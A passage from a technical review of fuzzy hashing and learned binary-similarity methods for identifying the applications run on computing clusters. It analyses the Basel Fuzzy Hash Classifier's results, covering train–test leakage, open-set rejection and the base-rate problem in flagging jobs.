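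These findings also help explain why earlier studies of ssdeep on malware had conflicting results. Pagani and colleagues re-examined 85 samples on which ssdeep had done well and found that it had matched files that were almost the same. In one family, 17 of 19 files had exactly the same code and data, and in two others the files contained an identical second program.

### Real updates

In the tests described so far, the researchers edited the programs themselves. Jakobs, Mahr and colleagues (2025), in *Bytewise approximate matching*, tested the same four hashes on software as its makers released it. (Jakobs and Mahr's group works on forensics in Germany and is not the Jakobsche team that studied clusters.) Their collection holds 3,089 builds of Firefox, 1,200 of Thunderbird and smaller numbers of the image editor GIMP and the media player VLC. It also includes the system programs of three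 Ubuntu releases, Fedora 40 and Windows 10 and 11, and 6,631 malware samples.

All four hashes matched some neighbouring releases of the desktop software. TLSH grouped the most versions together, but it also matched some late Windows versions of GIMP with very early ones, perhaps because of how it measures distance rather than because they share code.

The operating-system files were a harder test, closer to what happens when a computing centre upgrades its machines. The team compared files with the same name and location in different releases, between which the source, the compiler and the libraries may all have changed. ssdeep gave most of these pairs a score of 0. MRSHv2 gave most of them low scores, since a function that moves within the file falls into a different Bloom filter. sdhash did better with its smaller filters, but only TLSH detected the similarity consistently.

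None of the four sorted malware into families satisfactorily. ssdeep failed to match most samples, while TLSH became precise only at thresholds above 80.

An operator might prefer to fingerprint the copy of a program in memory, because a user can replace the file on disk after the job has started. But when Windows loads a 32-bit program at an unexpected address, it rewrites addresses throughout the code, and only TLSH tolerates these changes. Programs for 64-bit processors need less rewriting. TLSH does badly, however, when the memory image contains long stretches of zeros, which sdhash ignores.

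### Scores that are too high

The executable of a Go program includes the Go runtime, the support code that manages memory and schedules work. This code is much the same in every Go program. Jakobs and colleagues found that `ipp-usb`, a printer utility in Ubuntu, matched various pieces of Linux malware also written in Go. The hashes correctly matched files with many bytes in common, but such a match doesn't show what the programs do.

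The problem extends beyond Go. In *Family Ties* (2025), Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues grouped 79,993 malicious Windows files by their fuzzy hashes. With a threshold of 70, ssdeep reached a precision of 0.967 but a recall of only 0.172, because most families broke up into many small groups. TLSH's figures were almost the same. Despite the high precision, nine of ssdeep's ten largest groups contained more than one family, and in six of them the likely cause was a shared tool for packing or installing programs. One group held 173 files from 19 families, all scripts in the AutoIt language. A tool had packaged each script with the AutoIt interpreter, so the files looked alike whatever the scripts did.

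Programs from one software project also share a lot of code. *KEENHash* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap between `cp`, which copies files, and `ln`, which creates links to them. The two programs share about 72 per cent of their functions when both are compiled at `-O3`, while `cp` compiled at `-O3` shares only 63 per cent with `cp` compiled at `-O0`. An operator who looked only at overlap would therefore judge the `-O3` build of `cp` to be closer to `ln` than to its own `-O0` build.

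sdhash has an additional problem, which is an outright bug. The program counts the items in each Bloom filter and starts a new filter when the current one is full. Version 4.0 introduced larger filters as an option, but they are active even when the user has not chosen them. If a larger filter appears to hold an item already, sdhash can still add the item to the small filter without counting it. Small filters therefore overfill, and a filter with most of its bits set to 1 resembles almost any other. Jakobs and colleagues hashed more than 20,000 files and found the error in over half of them. In more than 3.5 per cent, it had left a filter with over half its bits set. Most Windows versions of Firefox scored above 90 against one another for this reason. Results from version 4.0 need checking again. The 2018 tests used version 3.4, which predates the faulty code, so sdhash's good results there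 should stand.

TLSH's high scores come from its design. When it compares two buckets, it adds 0 to the distance if both are in the same quarter, 1 if the quarters are neighbours, 2 if they are two apart, and 6 if one bucket is among the fullest and the other among the emptiest. For two unrelated files with randomly filled buckets, these cases have probabilities of 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 2/16. The expected distance per bucket is

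0 × 4/16 + 1 × 6/16 + 2 × 4/16 + 6 × 2/16 = 1.625,

which makes 208 for 128 buckets. The converted score is (300 − 208)/3, or about 31. Files of different lengths get a larger distance, but for two files of similar size a score of 31 is what pure chance produces. Real files are less random than that. Between compressed malware and Windows system programs, the bucket distance averaged about 170, which corresponds to a score of 43, and unrelated files occasionally reach 50. The 96 to 100 that TLSH gave after one-line edits is far above this level, but a TLSH score of 50 may mean nothing at all.

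### Comparing functions instead of bytes

Much of the newer research no longer uses raw bytes. The usual method splits an executable into its functions and translates each one into assembly code, a graph of its operations or something like C source. A neural network then turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers. The network is trained to give nearby vectors to different builds of the same source function, so a search for the nearest vector should find the same function in another build.

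*A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025) tested nine such tools on 12,453 executables. Given a function from one build, each tool had to find the same function from another build among 10,000 candidates. The two best tools, HermesSim and DeJina, ranked the correct function first in 88 and 89 per cent of cases when the optimisation level differed, and in 95 and 94 per cent when the compiler differed. When all build settings could vary, including the type of processor, the rates were 81 and 85 per cent, falling to 75 and 78 per cent with 100,000 candidates. Some older tools almost never succeeded. In the test across optimisation levels, more than four fifths of the best tools' failures involved inlining, where the compiler copies one function into another. If the compiler copies different functions into the two builds of a function,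 those builds contain different code.

A cluster operator wants to recognise whole programs. KEENHash, a method by Liu and colleagues designed for this, uses a language model to produce a vector for each function and combines the vectors into one fixed-length fingerprint. One of their test collections contains 235 GNU programs in 288 build settings, or 67,680 files. Given one build of a program, each method had to retrieve the others. The scores in the table below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when builds of the right program come earlier in the results. KEENHash has two variants, and the table shows the one that works better on programs with a lot of shared code.

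| Build given | Builds to find | ssdeep | TLSH | KEENHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-O2` | `-O3` | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| `-O3` | `-O0` | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| GCC | Clang | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| x86 processor | ARM processor | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

As in the 2018 results, TLSH is usable between neighbouring optimisation levels and nearly useless against `-O0`. KEENHash loses little in any row. When Liu and colleagues applied three kinds of obfuscation at once, KEENHash's other variant still scored 0.71, against 0.02 for TLSH and 0.01 for ssdeep. They also tested a method that compares only a program's printable strings. It scored a perfect 1.0 on builds of Mirai, but 0.19 after they encrypted the strings in the source code, which does not change the program's behaviour.

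KEENHash works only on executables it can decompile, which rules out many packed programs, and decompiling takes far more work than reading a file once. Searching is fast, however, and even the slower variant made 5.3 billion comparisons in under seven minutes on 48 processor cores. KEENHash also requires a build of the program to compare with, and an operator may have only the source code. For that case, *Behavioral Containment* (2026) matches functions in C source to stripped executables whose compiler and optimisation level are unknown.

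All of this assumes that both executables come from roughly the same source. *EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on programs that different people had written to solve the same programming-contest problems. It reports the AUC, the chance that a method scores a random matching pair above a random non-matching one, so guessing gives 0.5. HermesSim scored at least 0.96 in every test on recompiled open-source programs but 0.70 on the contest solutions, where the best method, SAFE, scored 0.86. HermesSim's worst mistakes involved a very easy problem about whether a train stops at a given station. One contestant's program moved the train along station by station, while another's just compared the station numbers. HermesSim compares operations, and those of the two programs have little in common.

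### Choosing a hash, and reading a zero

The best hash depends on what is likely to have changed. ssdeep and MRSHv2 can handle changes confined to one place, such as a message replaced by another of the same length or extra bytes at the end of the file. TLSH works best when a user has edited a program and rebuilt it with the same compiler, as long as the threshold is well above 50. For a large program built with a different setting, sdhash is better, in version 3.4 or with the bug repaired. For a change from GCC to Clang, or from `-O0` to full optimisation, the function-based methods are far more reliable, although the published tests do not compare them directly with sdhash. None of these methods reliably recognises a program after somebody has rewritten it from scratch.

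ssdeep's positive scores are still worth having, but its zeros are worth very little. Jakobsche and colleagues, whose LUMI data include recompiled climate code, describe a score of 0 as meaning that the files are "not similar at all". The tests do not support that reading. A zero is what ssdeep normally gives two unrelated programs, but it is also what it often gives two builds of the same one.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 99 per cent of unrelated pairs get an ssdeep score of zero, and so do 80 per cent of pairs that are different builds of the same program. If an operator initially thinks two files are equally likely to be the same program or unrelated, a score of zero should lower the probability that they are the same only from 50 to about 45 per cent. A positive score should raise it to about 95 per cent.

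## The Basel experiment: sorting 5,333 programs into 92 applications

An ssdeep score compares two files, so an operator who wants to name an unfamiliar program has to weigh scores from comparisons with thousands of known programs. Jakobsche and Ciorba automated that step with the Fuzzy Hash Classifier, a machine-learning program that takes an executable's ssdeep scores and returns an application name. They tested it on software installed at sciCORE, the University of Basel's computing centre.

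### Forerunners in Japan and the United States

Keiji Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) wanted to know which application each job on Japan's K computer was running, because applications differ in their power use and sudden swings in it can cause voltage drops. *Tracking HPC Applications through Hashes of Executables* (Kocak 2022) describes three rules the team tried for treating two executables as the same application: identical cryptographic hashes, identical sets of symbol names, or sufficiently similar sets of names. The cryptographic hash matched repeated runs of one file but not recompiled copies, so the team turned to symbol names. They also trained a model to predict the application from the job script before the job started. *Classifying jobs and predicting applications in HPC systems* (Narayanan 2022) puts the model's accuracy at 92 per cent.

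Jakobsche and Ciorba argue for storing a fuzzy hash of the list of symbol names rather than the list itself, because the full list takes up space and collecting it means reading the contents of users' files.

At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, Oehmen, Peterson and colleagues (2016), in *A Biosequence-based Approach to Software Characterization*, compared executables the way biologists compare proteins. Their patent, *Biosequence-based Approach to Analyzing Binaries*, describes the method. A disassembler translates the machine code back into named instructions. The method discards each instruction's arguments, including addresses, which change easily, and replaces the instruction with a letter for its type. Each function becomes a string of letters, and a version of BLAST, a standard program for comparing protein sequences, searches for stretches that match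 despite gaps and substitutions. The similarity of one executable to another is roughly the share of its functions that have a counterpart in the other.

The team tested this on 22 variants of the chemistry package ADF, mixed with other scientific programs. The area under the curve was above 0.9 for ADF as a whole and above 0.99 for a closely related subgroup. However, the similarity threshold had to drop to between 35 and 44 per cent to catch 90 per cent of all the ADF variants. Unlike ssdeep, the method also has to disassemble every file.

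### The files from sciCORE

Jakobsche and Ciorba collected their executables from the directories where sciCORE keeps software for biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. The path to each file provided its label, for example:

```
OpenMalaria/46.0-iomkl-2019.01/openmalaria
OpenMalaria/43.1-foss-2021a/openmalaria
```

The top folder gives the application's name, and the next one gives its version and toolchain (the compilers and libraries used to build it). The `iomkl` toolchain uses Intel's compilers, and `foss` uses GCC. These two OpenMalaria files therefore differ in both source code and compiler, yet their symbol names have a similarity score of 79.

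An application qualified if sciCORE had at least three versions of it. Within each application, the researchers kept only programs that were present in every version and still had their symbol tables. This left 5,333 executables from 92 applications, most of them for biology. These rules favour the method somewhat, since a program found in every version has probably changed less than one found in only some.

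A "version" in this collection can also be another build of the same release. All three versions of Velvet, which assembles DNA sequences, are release 1.2.10, compiled with different toolchains. Velvet therefore tests the classifier on recompiled code but not on updated code.

### From similarity scores to a name

The researchers computed three ssdeep hashes for each file: one of the raw bytes, one of the printable strings, and one of the names of global functions, which the standard tool `nm` extracts from the symbol table. Jakobsche and colleagues later used the same three types of hash on LUMI.

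The researchers trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on the scores between files. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a file's symbol names score above 60 against a known Velvet program. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the training files, so the trees make different mistakes, and the forest combines their answers into a probability for each application. If the highest probability falls below a threshold, the classifier labels the file "unknown". The researchers gave files from small applications more weight in training, because otherwise the forest could do well by being accurate mainly on the large ones.

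The researchers set aside 19 applications, with 852 files, for testing only. They randomly split each of the other 73 applications' files, with about 60 per cent for training and 40 per cent for testing. This gave 2,688 training files and 2,645 test files, including 1,793 from the 73 applications used in training. They tuned the threshold and the forest's other settings on the training files alone. OpenMalaria, the paper's main example, happened to be among the applications set aside.

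### What the score of 0.90 consists of

The classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.90 and a micro F1 of 0.89. The macro F1 is the average of 74 scores, one for each known application and one for the label "unknown". Of the 73 known applications, 45 have a perfect score, and the other 28 average about 0.75.

| Application | Test files | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kentUtils | 352 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
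| FSL | 351 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rosetta | 114 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| BigDFT | 28 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Cell-Ranger | 28 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| MUMmer | 26 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| CellRanger | 20 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| HTSlib | 6 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| prodigal | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Many of the perfect scores are based on very few files. Eleven applications, including the gene finder prodigal, had only one test file each. Together they count eleven times as much in the macro average as FSL, a brain-imaging package with 351 files. The micro average gives more weight to large applications, and FSL and the genome utilities in kentUtils supply 39 per cent of the test files from known applications. Jakobsche and Ciorba warn that the overall figures could mislead anyone who ignores the differences between applications.

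The published precision and recall figures allow a rough breakdown of the classifier's errors. Of the 1,793 files from known applications, it named about 96 per cent correctly, labelled nearly 60 "unknown", and gave only about ten the name of a different known application. So it hardly ever confused two applications it had been trained on, and most of its errors involved the applications the researchers had withheld.

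BigDFT and MUMmer scored low for different reasons. For BigDFT, which simulates the electrons in molecules and materials, the classifier found 27 of 28 files but also mislabelled 22 files from other applications as BigDFT. For MUMmer, which compares genomes, it found only 18 of 26 files and mislabelled one file from another application. Jakobsche and Ciorba suggest that some applications change more between versions than others. That may well explain MUMmer's score, but not BigDFT's low precision, which came from other programs that resembled it.

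The labels also contained an error. sciCORE had filed Cell Ranger, which analyses data from single cells, under two names, with versions 2.1.1 to 3.1.0 in `Cell-Ranger` and versions 4.0.0 to 7.1.0 in `CellRanger`. According to the paper, the classifier confused the two, which lowered both scores. But the classifier missed only three `Cell-Ranger` files and one `CellRanger` file, so it can have confused them at most four times. It wrongly labelled 39 files `Cell-Ranger`, and at least 38 of those must have come from other applications. The double filing therefore accounts for very little of the low score.

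### Why symbol names matter most

In a random forest, one can measure how much each kind of input contributed to the decisions. With the total set to 1, symbol names contributed 0.79, printable strings 0.14 and raw bytes 0.07.

The tests on recompiled programs make this unsurprising. Recompiling makes small changes throughout the executable, which ssdeep handles badly, but leaves most function names unchanged. The list of names is also much shorter than the program, so a single change disrupts less of the comparison.

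The order of the list probably helps too. By default, `nm` sorts names alphabetically, so the list stays the same when the linker moves a function to another part of the file. A new function adds one line, the kind of change ssdeep handles best. Printable strings, by contrast, are listed in file order, and programmers often reword messages when they change the code.

Narayanan's earlier student project at Basel got a different result. Printable strings worked better than the output of `nm`, probably because Narayanan hashed the complete output, which includes an address beside most of the names. Addresses change with almost every build, so including them removes much of the advantage of using names. The project also hashed the list of shared libraries that each program needs. The programs in the test needed much the same libraries, and ssdeep put all 45 programs written for one programming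 model into a single group.

However, the weight of 0.79 doesn't measure how well symbol names would do alone. Jakobsche and Ciorba don't report results for a classifier that uses only the names, or for one that leaves them out. They also excluded every file without a symbol table, so the names were always available.

The 0.07 may reflect the limits of ssdeep more than a lack of useful information in the raw bytes. In a Basel bachelor's thesis, *A Study of Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Recognition*, Zeqiri (2024) compared fuzzy hashes on 2,066 main executables from 334 applications at sciCORE. On raw files, the area under the curve was 0.78 for ssdeep and 0.91 for TLSH. On printable strings alone, TLSH scored 0.86. A classifier built on TLSH might therefore rely much more on the raw bytes.

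### Sibling programs on both sides of the split

Jakobsche and Ciorba divided the programs into training and test sets file by file rather than version by version. This is a weakness because many applications consist of several programs, so programs from the same build can end up in both sets. Velvet, for example, has six files, because each of its three builds contains the programs `velveth` and `velvetg`. Four of the six went into training. For either of the two test files, the chance that the other program from the same build was in the training set is 4/5.

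A test file from a large collection almost certainly has a sibling from the same build in the training set. kentUtils supplied about 880 files, so even ten versions would average about 88 programs each. Programs from one build share a compiler, libraries and often much of their source code. A test file can therefore score high because the classifier was trained on its siblings, rather than because the classifier can recognise a new version.

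An operator has a harder task because when a user installs a new release, all its programs are new at once, and the classifier can compare them only with older releases. The experiment could have tested this directly by keeping the newest version of every application out of the training set.

The results for Cell Ranger hint that the classifier learned to recognise particular releases. The application had two labels, one for older versions and one for newer ones, and the classifier almost never confused them. The program may have changed a great deal between versions 3 and 4, but having training files from the same releases as the test files would have made the two labels much easier to separate.

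Researchers in neighbouring fields call this problem train–test leakage. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, argue that it confuses memorisation with generalisation. They add that an analyst can often identify known malware by simpler means, such as a stored signature, so a model is most useful on files that have no close match in the training data. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) criticises datasets that split code from a single commit (one recorded change to a project) between the training and test sets.

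Leakage inflates scores by widely varying amounts. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, studied image classifiers trained on pictures made from the bytes of malware. When they divided the data so that no near-duplicates fell on both sides of the split and retrained the classifiers, accuracy dropped by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five of seven collections and showed no significant drop on the other two. Removing files with identical cryptographic hashes had not solved the problem, because different files can produce the same picture. The Basel files are also all distinct, but some could still be closely related.

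These figures don't transfer directly to Basel, since two programs from one package are usually less alike than two near-duplicate pictures. Zeqiri's thesis shows more directly how much ssdeep depends on having closely related files in the collection. On 208,646 malware samples, ssdeep's area under the curve was 0.995. It fell to 0.715 when Zeqiri cut the collection to about a hundredth of its size, keeping at least two samples per family.

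The small applications in the Basel data provide a partial check. An application with one test file had only three or four files in total and at least three versions, so each version can have supplied only one program. The classifier correctly identified all eleven of these files without any siblings. Another 17 applications had two test files each and few possible siblings, and it correctly identified 30 of those 34 files. The combined result is 41 of 45, or 91 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent for all known applications.

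So leakage probably added only a few points to the score. The sample is small, though, and some of these "versions" may be rebuilds of the same release, as Velvet's are. Zeqiri's results also raise the question of how much the random forest improves on taking the name of the best-matching known file. Jakobsche and Ciorba do not report that comparison.

### Changing the input leaves the hash untouched

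A program normally reads its input from separate files or from the command line. When a malaria researcher runs OpenMalaria on a different region, the executable and all its hashes stay the same. This is why exact matching often works on a cluster.

Methods that rely on resource use lack this stability. Vitor Ramos and colleagues (2019), whose work Jakobsche and Ciorba cite, grouped programs by readings from the processor's performance counters and sometimes found the same application in several groups. They concluded that a different input size can change a program's behaviour or activate code that otherwise never runs. A hash of the executable avoids this difficulty and is available before the job starts, whereas some methods based on resource use produce a result only after the job has finished.

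The hash does not show what the user asked the program to do. Narayanan notes that some applications behave very differently depending on their input arguments, which makes a label less useful, but adds that this does not affect security. That is true when the aim is to catch a known cryptocurrency miner, which is unwelcome whatever its settings. But it does affect a check on declared purpose, because a permitted program can do forbidden work without changing its hash, as when a chemistry package is used to model a poison instead of a medicine.

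Some programs have their input compiled into the executable. Narayanan worked with the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a set of test programs for supercomputers in which the user chooses the problem size when compiling. The benchmark `bt` therefore has a separate executable for each size. Exact hashes can't show that these executables are related, but fuzzy hashes of the printable strings in the five smallest scored between 88 and 94 against one another, high enough to recognise the program despite the different inputs.

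### No deep-learning frameworks among the 92

None of the 92 applications is a deep-learning framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. PSIPRED, which predicts protein structure, uses small neural networks that are already trained. MATLAB, a commercial system for numerical computing, can train a neural network by running a user's script, but a match with MATLAB shows only that MATLAB is running, not what the script does.

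The choice of directories may explain the gap, since the researchers collected software for particular sciences. Other centres file AI software separately. Kennesaw State University's *Software Module Index*, for example, lists PyTorch under "ai" but AUGUSTUS and BCFtools, which both appear in the Basel data, under "bio". The score of 0.90 therefore applies to conventional scientific programs and may not hold for AI training.

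### Stripped files, scripts and users' own programs

Jakobsche and Ciorba state that their approach does not work on stripped executables. Without a symbol table there are no function names to hash, so the classifier loses the input it relies on most. It could still use the raw bytes and the printable strings, but they did not measure its performance on those alone. They mention the dynamic call tree, a record of which functions call which while the program runs, as a possible substitute. Collecting it would require observing the job, so the method would no longer be a quick check of a file.

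The other limit they name is that the method can't distinguish jobs that run through Bash or Python, because the executable is then only the interpreter. They write that telling these jobs apart would need more invasive analysis.

The experiment also covered only software that the centre's staff had installed. Jakobsche and Ciorba expect the method to work equally well on programs that users compile themselves, by matching them with installed versions or by comparing a user's new programs with earlier ones. That is plausible for a user who downloads OpenMalaria and builds it with the usual settings, but the centre would have no installed version of a program that a doctoral student wrote last month. The data also contained no malicious software, so the experiment did not test how well the classifier would catch a cryptocurrency miner.

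An operator would also have to obtain the right file. Jakobsche and Ciorba propose using Slurm's prolog, a script that the scheduler runs before each job, but they did not build this part. In Zeqiri's prototype, hashing a file and looking up its closest match took about 0.3 seconds over a home network, although hashing alone took more than five seconds for some large executables. Zeqiri considered finding the main program harder, because a job script may call several other scripts before that program starts. An operator could wait to see which process runs longest or uses the most processor time, but an unwanted program would already have been running by then.

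## Programs the Basel classifier had never seen

No list of known programs is complete, so a classifier also has to recognise when a program is not on its list. Jakobsche and Ciorba kept 19 randomly chosen applications out of training, and the correct label for all 852 test files from these applications was "unknown". Schrodinger, a commercial drug-design suite, supplied 195 of the files and Quantum ESPRESSO, which calculates the electronic structure of materials, supplied 178, while CHARMM supplied only three. Schrodinger and Quantum ESPRESSO together make up 44 per cent of the unknown files, so the overall result depends heavily on them.

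For the label "unknown", the classifier had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.75. In numbers of files:

caught: 0.75 × 852 = 639

missed: 852 − 639 = 213

all files labelled "unknown": 639 / 0.92 ≈ 695

known files wrongly labelled "unknown": 695 − 639 = 56

The published figures have only two decimals, so each count could be off by about four. The classifier gave one in four unfamiliar programs the name of a familiar one. It also wrongly flagged 56 of the 1,793 known files, or 3.1 per cent, as unfamiliar.

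### The confidence threshold

Suppose the classifier gives a file a name only if the highest probability is at least 0.5. A file with a probability of 0.7 for Velvet gets that name, while a file whose highest probability is 0.3, for Rosetta, is labeled "unknown". Raising the threshold to 0.8 would make the Velvet file "unknown" as well.

Jakobsche and Ciorba chose the threshold that gave the best combination of F1 scores within the training data, so it balances naming known programs against rejecting unknown ones. They point out that an operator who mainly wants to catch unknown programs can raise it and accept more false alarms. As they raised the threshold during tuning, the micro F1 stayed high because the classifier correctly rejected more of the many unknown files, but the macro F1 fell because it also rejected more files from individual known applications. Some small applications do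 badly even at the chosen threshold. The classifier recognised only two of five files from BWA, which aligns DNA sequences, and one of three from Salmon, which measures gene activity, and a higher threshold could not improve either result.

A much older study, *Analysis of XDMoD/SUPReMM Data Using Machine Learning Techniques* (Gallo, White and colleagues, 2015), applied a probability threshold to real jobs from Stampede, a supercomputer in Texas. Its classifier identified applications from the jobs' resource use. With a required probability of 0.9, it still named an application for more than 85 per cent of test jobs from known applications. Among jobs whose executables had unfamiliar names, at most about 20 per cent reached even 0.8. Nobody knew what these unfamiliar jobs were, so the study can't show whether the names given to that 20 per cent were right. The Basel experiment can show whether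 its classifier's names were right, because the researchers knew the correct answer in every case.

### Where the 213 missed files went

Jakobsche and Ciorba don't report which withheld program received which name. Their precision figures do show which names the classifier gave out too often:

| Name given | Rightly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Rosetta | 97 | 50 |
| Cell-Ranger | 25 | 39 |
| InterProScan | 101 | 34 |
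| BigDFT | 27 | 22 |
| XDS | 34 | 20 |
| Augustus | 10 | 14 |
| TopHat | 19 | 10 |

These seven names account for more than four fifths of all wrong names, including the few that went to known files.

The Augustus row partly reflects a labelling accident. sciCORE had filed this gene-finding program under two spellings, and the random draw put "Augustus" in the training set and "AUGUSTUS" among the withheld applications. Labelling an AUGUSTUS file "Augustus" therefore counted as an error, even though it identified the right program. Jakobsche and Ciorba say that this skewed the results, but it can explain at most 14 of the 213 misses. Without those 14 files, recall rises from 0.75 to 0.76.

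Shared code may explain some of the others, although this is inference. The withheld applications included BLAST, a widely used search tool. InterProScan, which classifies proteins, comes with copies of other groups' search tools, so a BLAST file labelled "InterProScan" could closely resemble one that InterProScan contains. BigDFT and Quantum ESPRESSO do similar calculations and can both use the library libxc, which was also withheld.

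But shared code can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier rarely confused some obviously related programs. SAMtools is built on HTSlib, which the classifier had been trained on, yet it mislabeled only about three files as HTSlib and none as BCFtools, which uses the same library. It also labeled none of the 18 Kraken files as Kraken2, Kraken's successor.

Some misses may involve no resemblance between files. A file that scores 0 against every training file still follows a path through each decision tree, and probably ends up grouped with training files that also matched very little. The classifier could therefore assign unfamiliar programs to an application whose own files have little in common. Rosetta, a large package for modelling proteins, might be such an application, since the classifier also failed to recognise 17 of its 114 genuine test files. An operator could check for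 this by looking at the highest ssdeep score behind each name the classifier assigns.

### Alternatives to a single threshold

Open-set recognition is the task of identifying members of known classes while rejecting everything else. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) explains that the usual threshold has a basic weakness because researchers set it using only known classes, without knowing how inputs from unknown classes will score. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo et al. (2025) treat thresholds as useful baselines but not complete solutions.

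Raising the threshold helps least with unknown samples that closely resemble a known class, because the classifier is confident about them. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found this failure across many threshold methods and showed that a better image encoder can make it worse. Their alternative accepts a sample only if there is enough evidence specific to the predicted class. On images of birds, aircraft and other objects, it confidently accepted far fewer unknown samples while rejecting the same share of known ones.

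A simple version for executables would accept the name "Rosetta" only if the file scores at least, say, 50 against some known Rosetta file. That would remove names given to files that score zero against every known file. It would not help with an unfamiliar program that scores high because it contains the same library as a known Rosetta file.

Another option is a separate threshold for each class. *Open-Set RF Fingerprinting via Improved Prototype Learning* (2023), which is about recognising radio transmitters, uses the gap between the best match and the second-best. For each class, the method takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this gap among correctly recognised samples, and rejects a new sample whose gap is below

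τ = μ − κσ,

where κ is at least 1. Suppose genuine Velvet files have an average gap of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and Rosetta files 0.40 with 0.15. With κ = 1, the thresholds are 0.75 and 0.25, so a file with a gap of 0.50 is too doubtful for Velvet but good enough for Rosetta.

This suits classes that differ in how tightly their members cluster, but it is lenient in the same cases where the Basel classifier seems to have been too lenient. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, κ = 1 also rejects 16 per cent of genuine files, five times the Basel rate, and κ = 2 rejects about 2 per cent. A single validation file is not enough to estimate an application's standard deviation, and many of the Basel applications have only one.

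An operator could also collect programs that nobody needs to name and train the classifier to label them "other". *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (2017) calls the equivalent in face recognition "known unknowns", people whom the system has been shown but does not need to identify. In that study, a method designed for open sets beat a threshold on similarity scores. All of these tests used pictures or radio signals, so we can only guess how much the methods would improve results on executables.

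### Why most flags could be wrong

In the Basel test, 32 per cent of the files came from unfamiliar applications. If unfamiliar programs are much rarer on a real cluster, most flags will be false alarms, even though the classifier is no worse. Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 run unfamiliar programs, and the error rates stay the same. The classifier catches 75 of the 100, but it also flags 3.1 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 307 jobs. Only 75 of the 382 flags are right, or about one in five. The same sum for other shares of unfamiliar programs gives:

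| Unfamiliar jobs among 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 (as in the test) | 2,400 | 211 | 92% |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 248 | 86% |
| 100 | 75 | 307 | 20% |

Security researchers call this the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection in 2000, and *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) advises researchers to discuss false alarms in relation to how common harmless cases are. In the example with 100 unfamiliar jobs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.1 to 0.76 per cent for half the flags to be right, and to about 0.08 per cent for nine tenths to be right. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) puts the rate for most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around 1 per cent, with rare exceptions at 0.1 per cent.

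The calculation's weakest assumption is that files can be treated as jobs. Each file counted once in the test, but a popular program may run hundreds of thousands of times on a cluster. *Current System Load*, a statistics page for Britain's national supercomputer, ARCHER2, lists 1,822,055 job steps for September 2026 (a job step is usually one launch of a program within a job). CASTEP, a materials program with 29 users that month, accounts for a quarter of them. If a classifier wrongly flagged one widely used build of CASTEP, the resulting false alarms could far outnumber all others, whereas if it recognised every build, CASTEP's job steps would produce no false alarms.

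Once staff have cleared a file, they can store its exact hash (SHA-256) and ignore later runs of it. The fuzzy check then applies only to new files. Unfamiliar programs probably make up much more than 1 per cent of these, so a larger share of the flags would be correct. But the error rates would probably be higher than in Basel, where the training set included files from the same builds as many of the test files.

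Data from ARCHER2 give some idea of how common unfamiliar programs are. Turner (2022) explains in *Software usage data on ARCHER2* that the centre compares the executable's name in Slurm's records with a list of patterns for known software. In February 2026, 59 per cent of job steps and 21.0 per cent of the computing time matched no pattern. In September 2026, the figures were 19 and 16.2 per cent. Some of the unmatched programs are familiar software under an odd name, which a fuzzy hash might recognise. The matching also fails when a user puts another command, such as `time`, in front of the program. Even so, the true share of unfamiliar programs is likely to be well above 1 per cent.

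At 20 per cent, the flags would be right 86 per cent of the time, but there would be 1,748 of them for every 10,000 jobs, and nearly all of them would be for honest work.

### Unknown is not undeclared, and known is not compliant

In September, 428 of ARCHER2's 848 users and 80 of its 107 projects ran unrecognised software. Half the users were surely not breaking the terms of their allocations. Jakobsche and Ciorba write only that an unknown program "might be deviating from allocation purpose". If ten of the 10,000 jobs breached their declared purpose, and all ten ran unfamiliar programs, the classifier would catch seven or eight of them, but fewer than one in 200 of the jobs it flagged would be breaches.

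Recognizing a program also doesn't show that the job is allowed. If a member of a malaria project uses its computing time to run Rosetta for a friend's drug company, the classifier may name the program correctly and raise no flag, because Rosetta is on its list. To notice the breach, the operator needs to know which programs to expect under that project's allocation. Jakobsche and Ciorba propose comparing the programs that run with those expected for the allocation, but their experiment used one list for the whole cluster.

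A list of expected programs for each allocation would also make some of the 213 misses harmless. If the classifier mistook an unfamiliar program for Rosetta, the job would still be flagged in a project that otherwise runs only OpenMalaria. But shorter lists would flag honest changes of method more often, and no list would help detect someone using the expected program for the wrong client. Staff would still have to ask the user what the job is for, so a flag is a better reason to ask than to stop the job.

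### Programs that researchers write themselves

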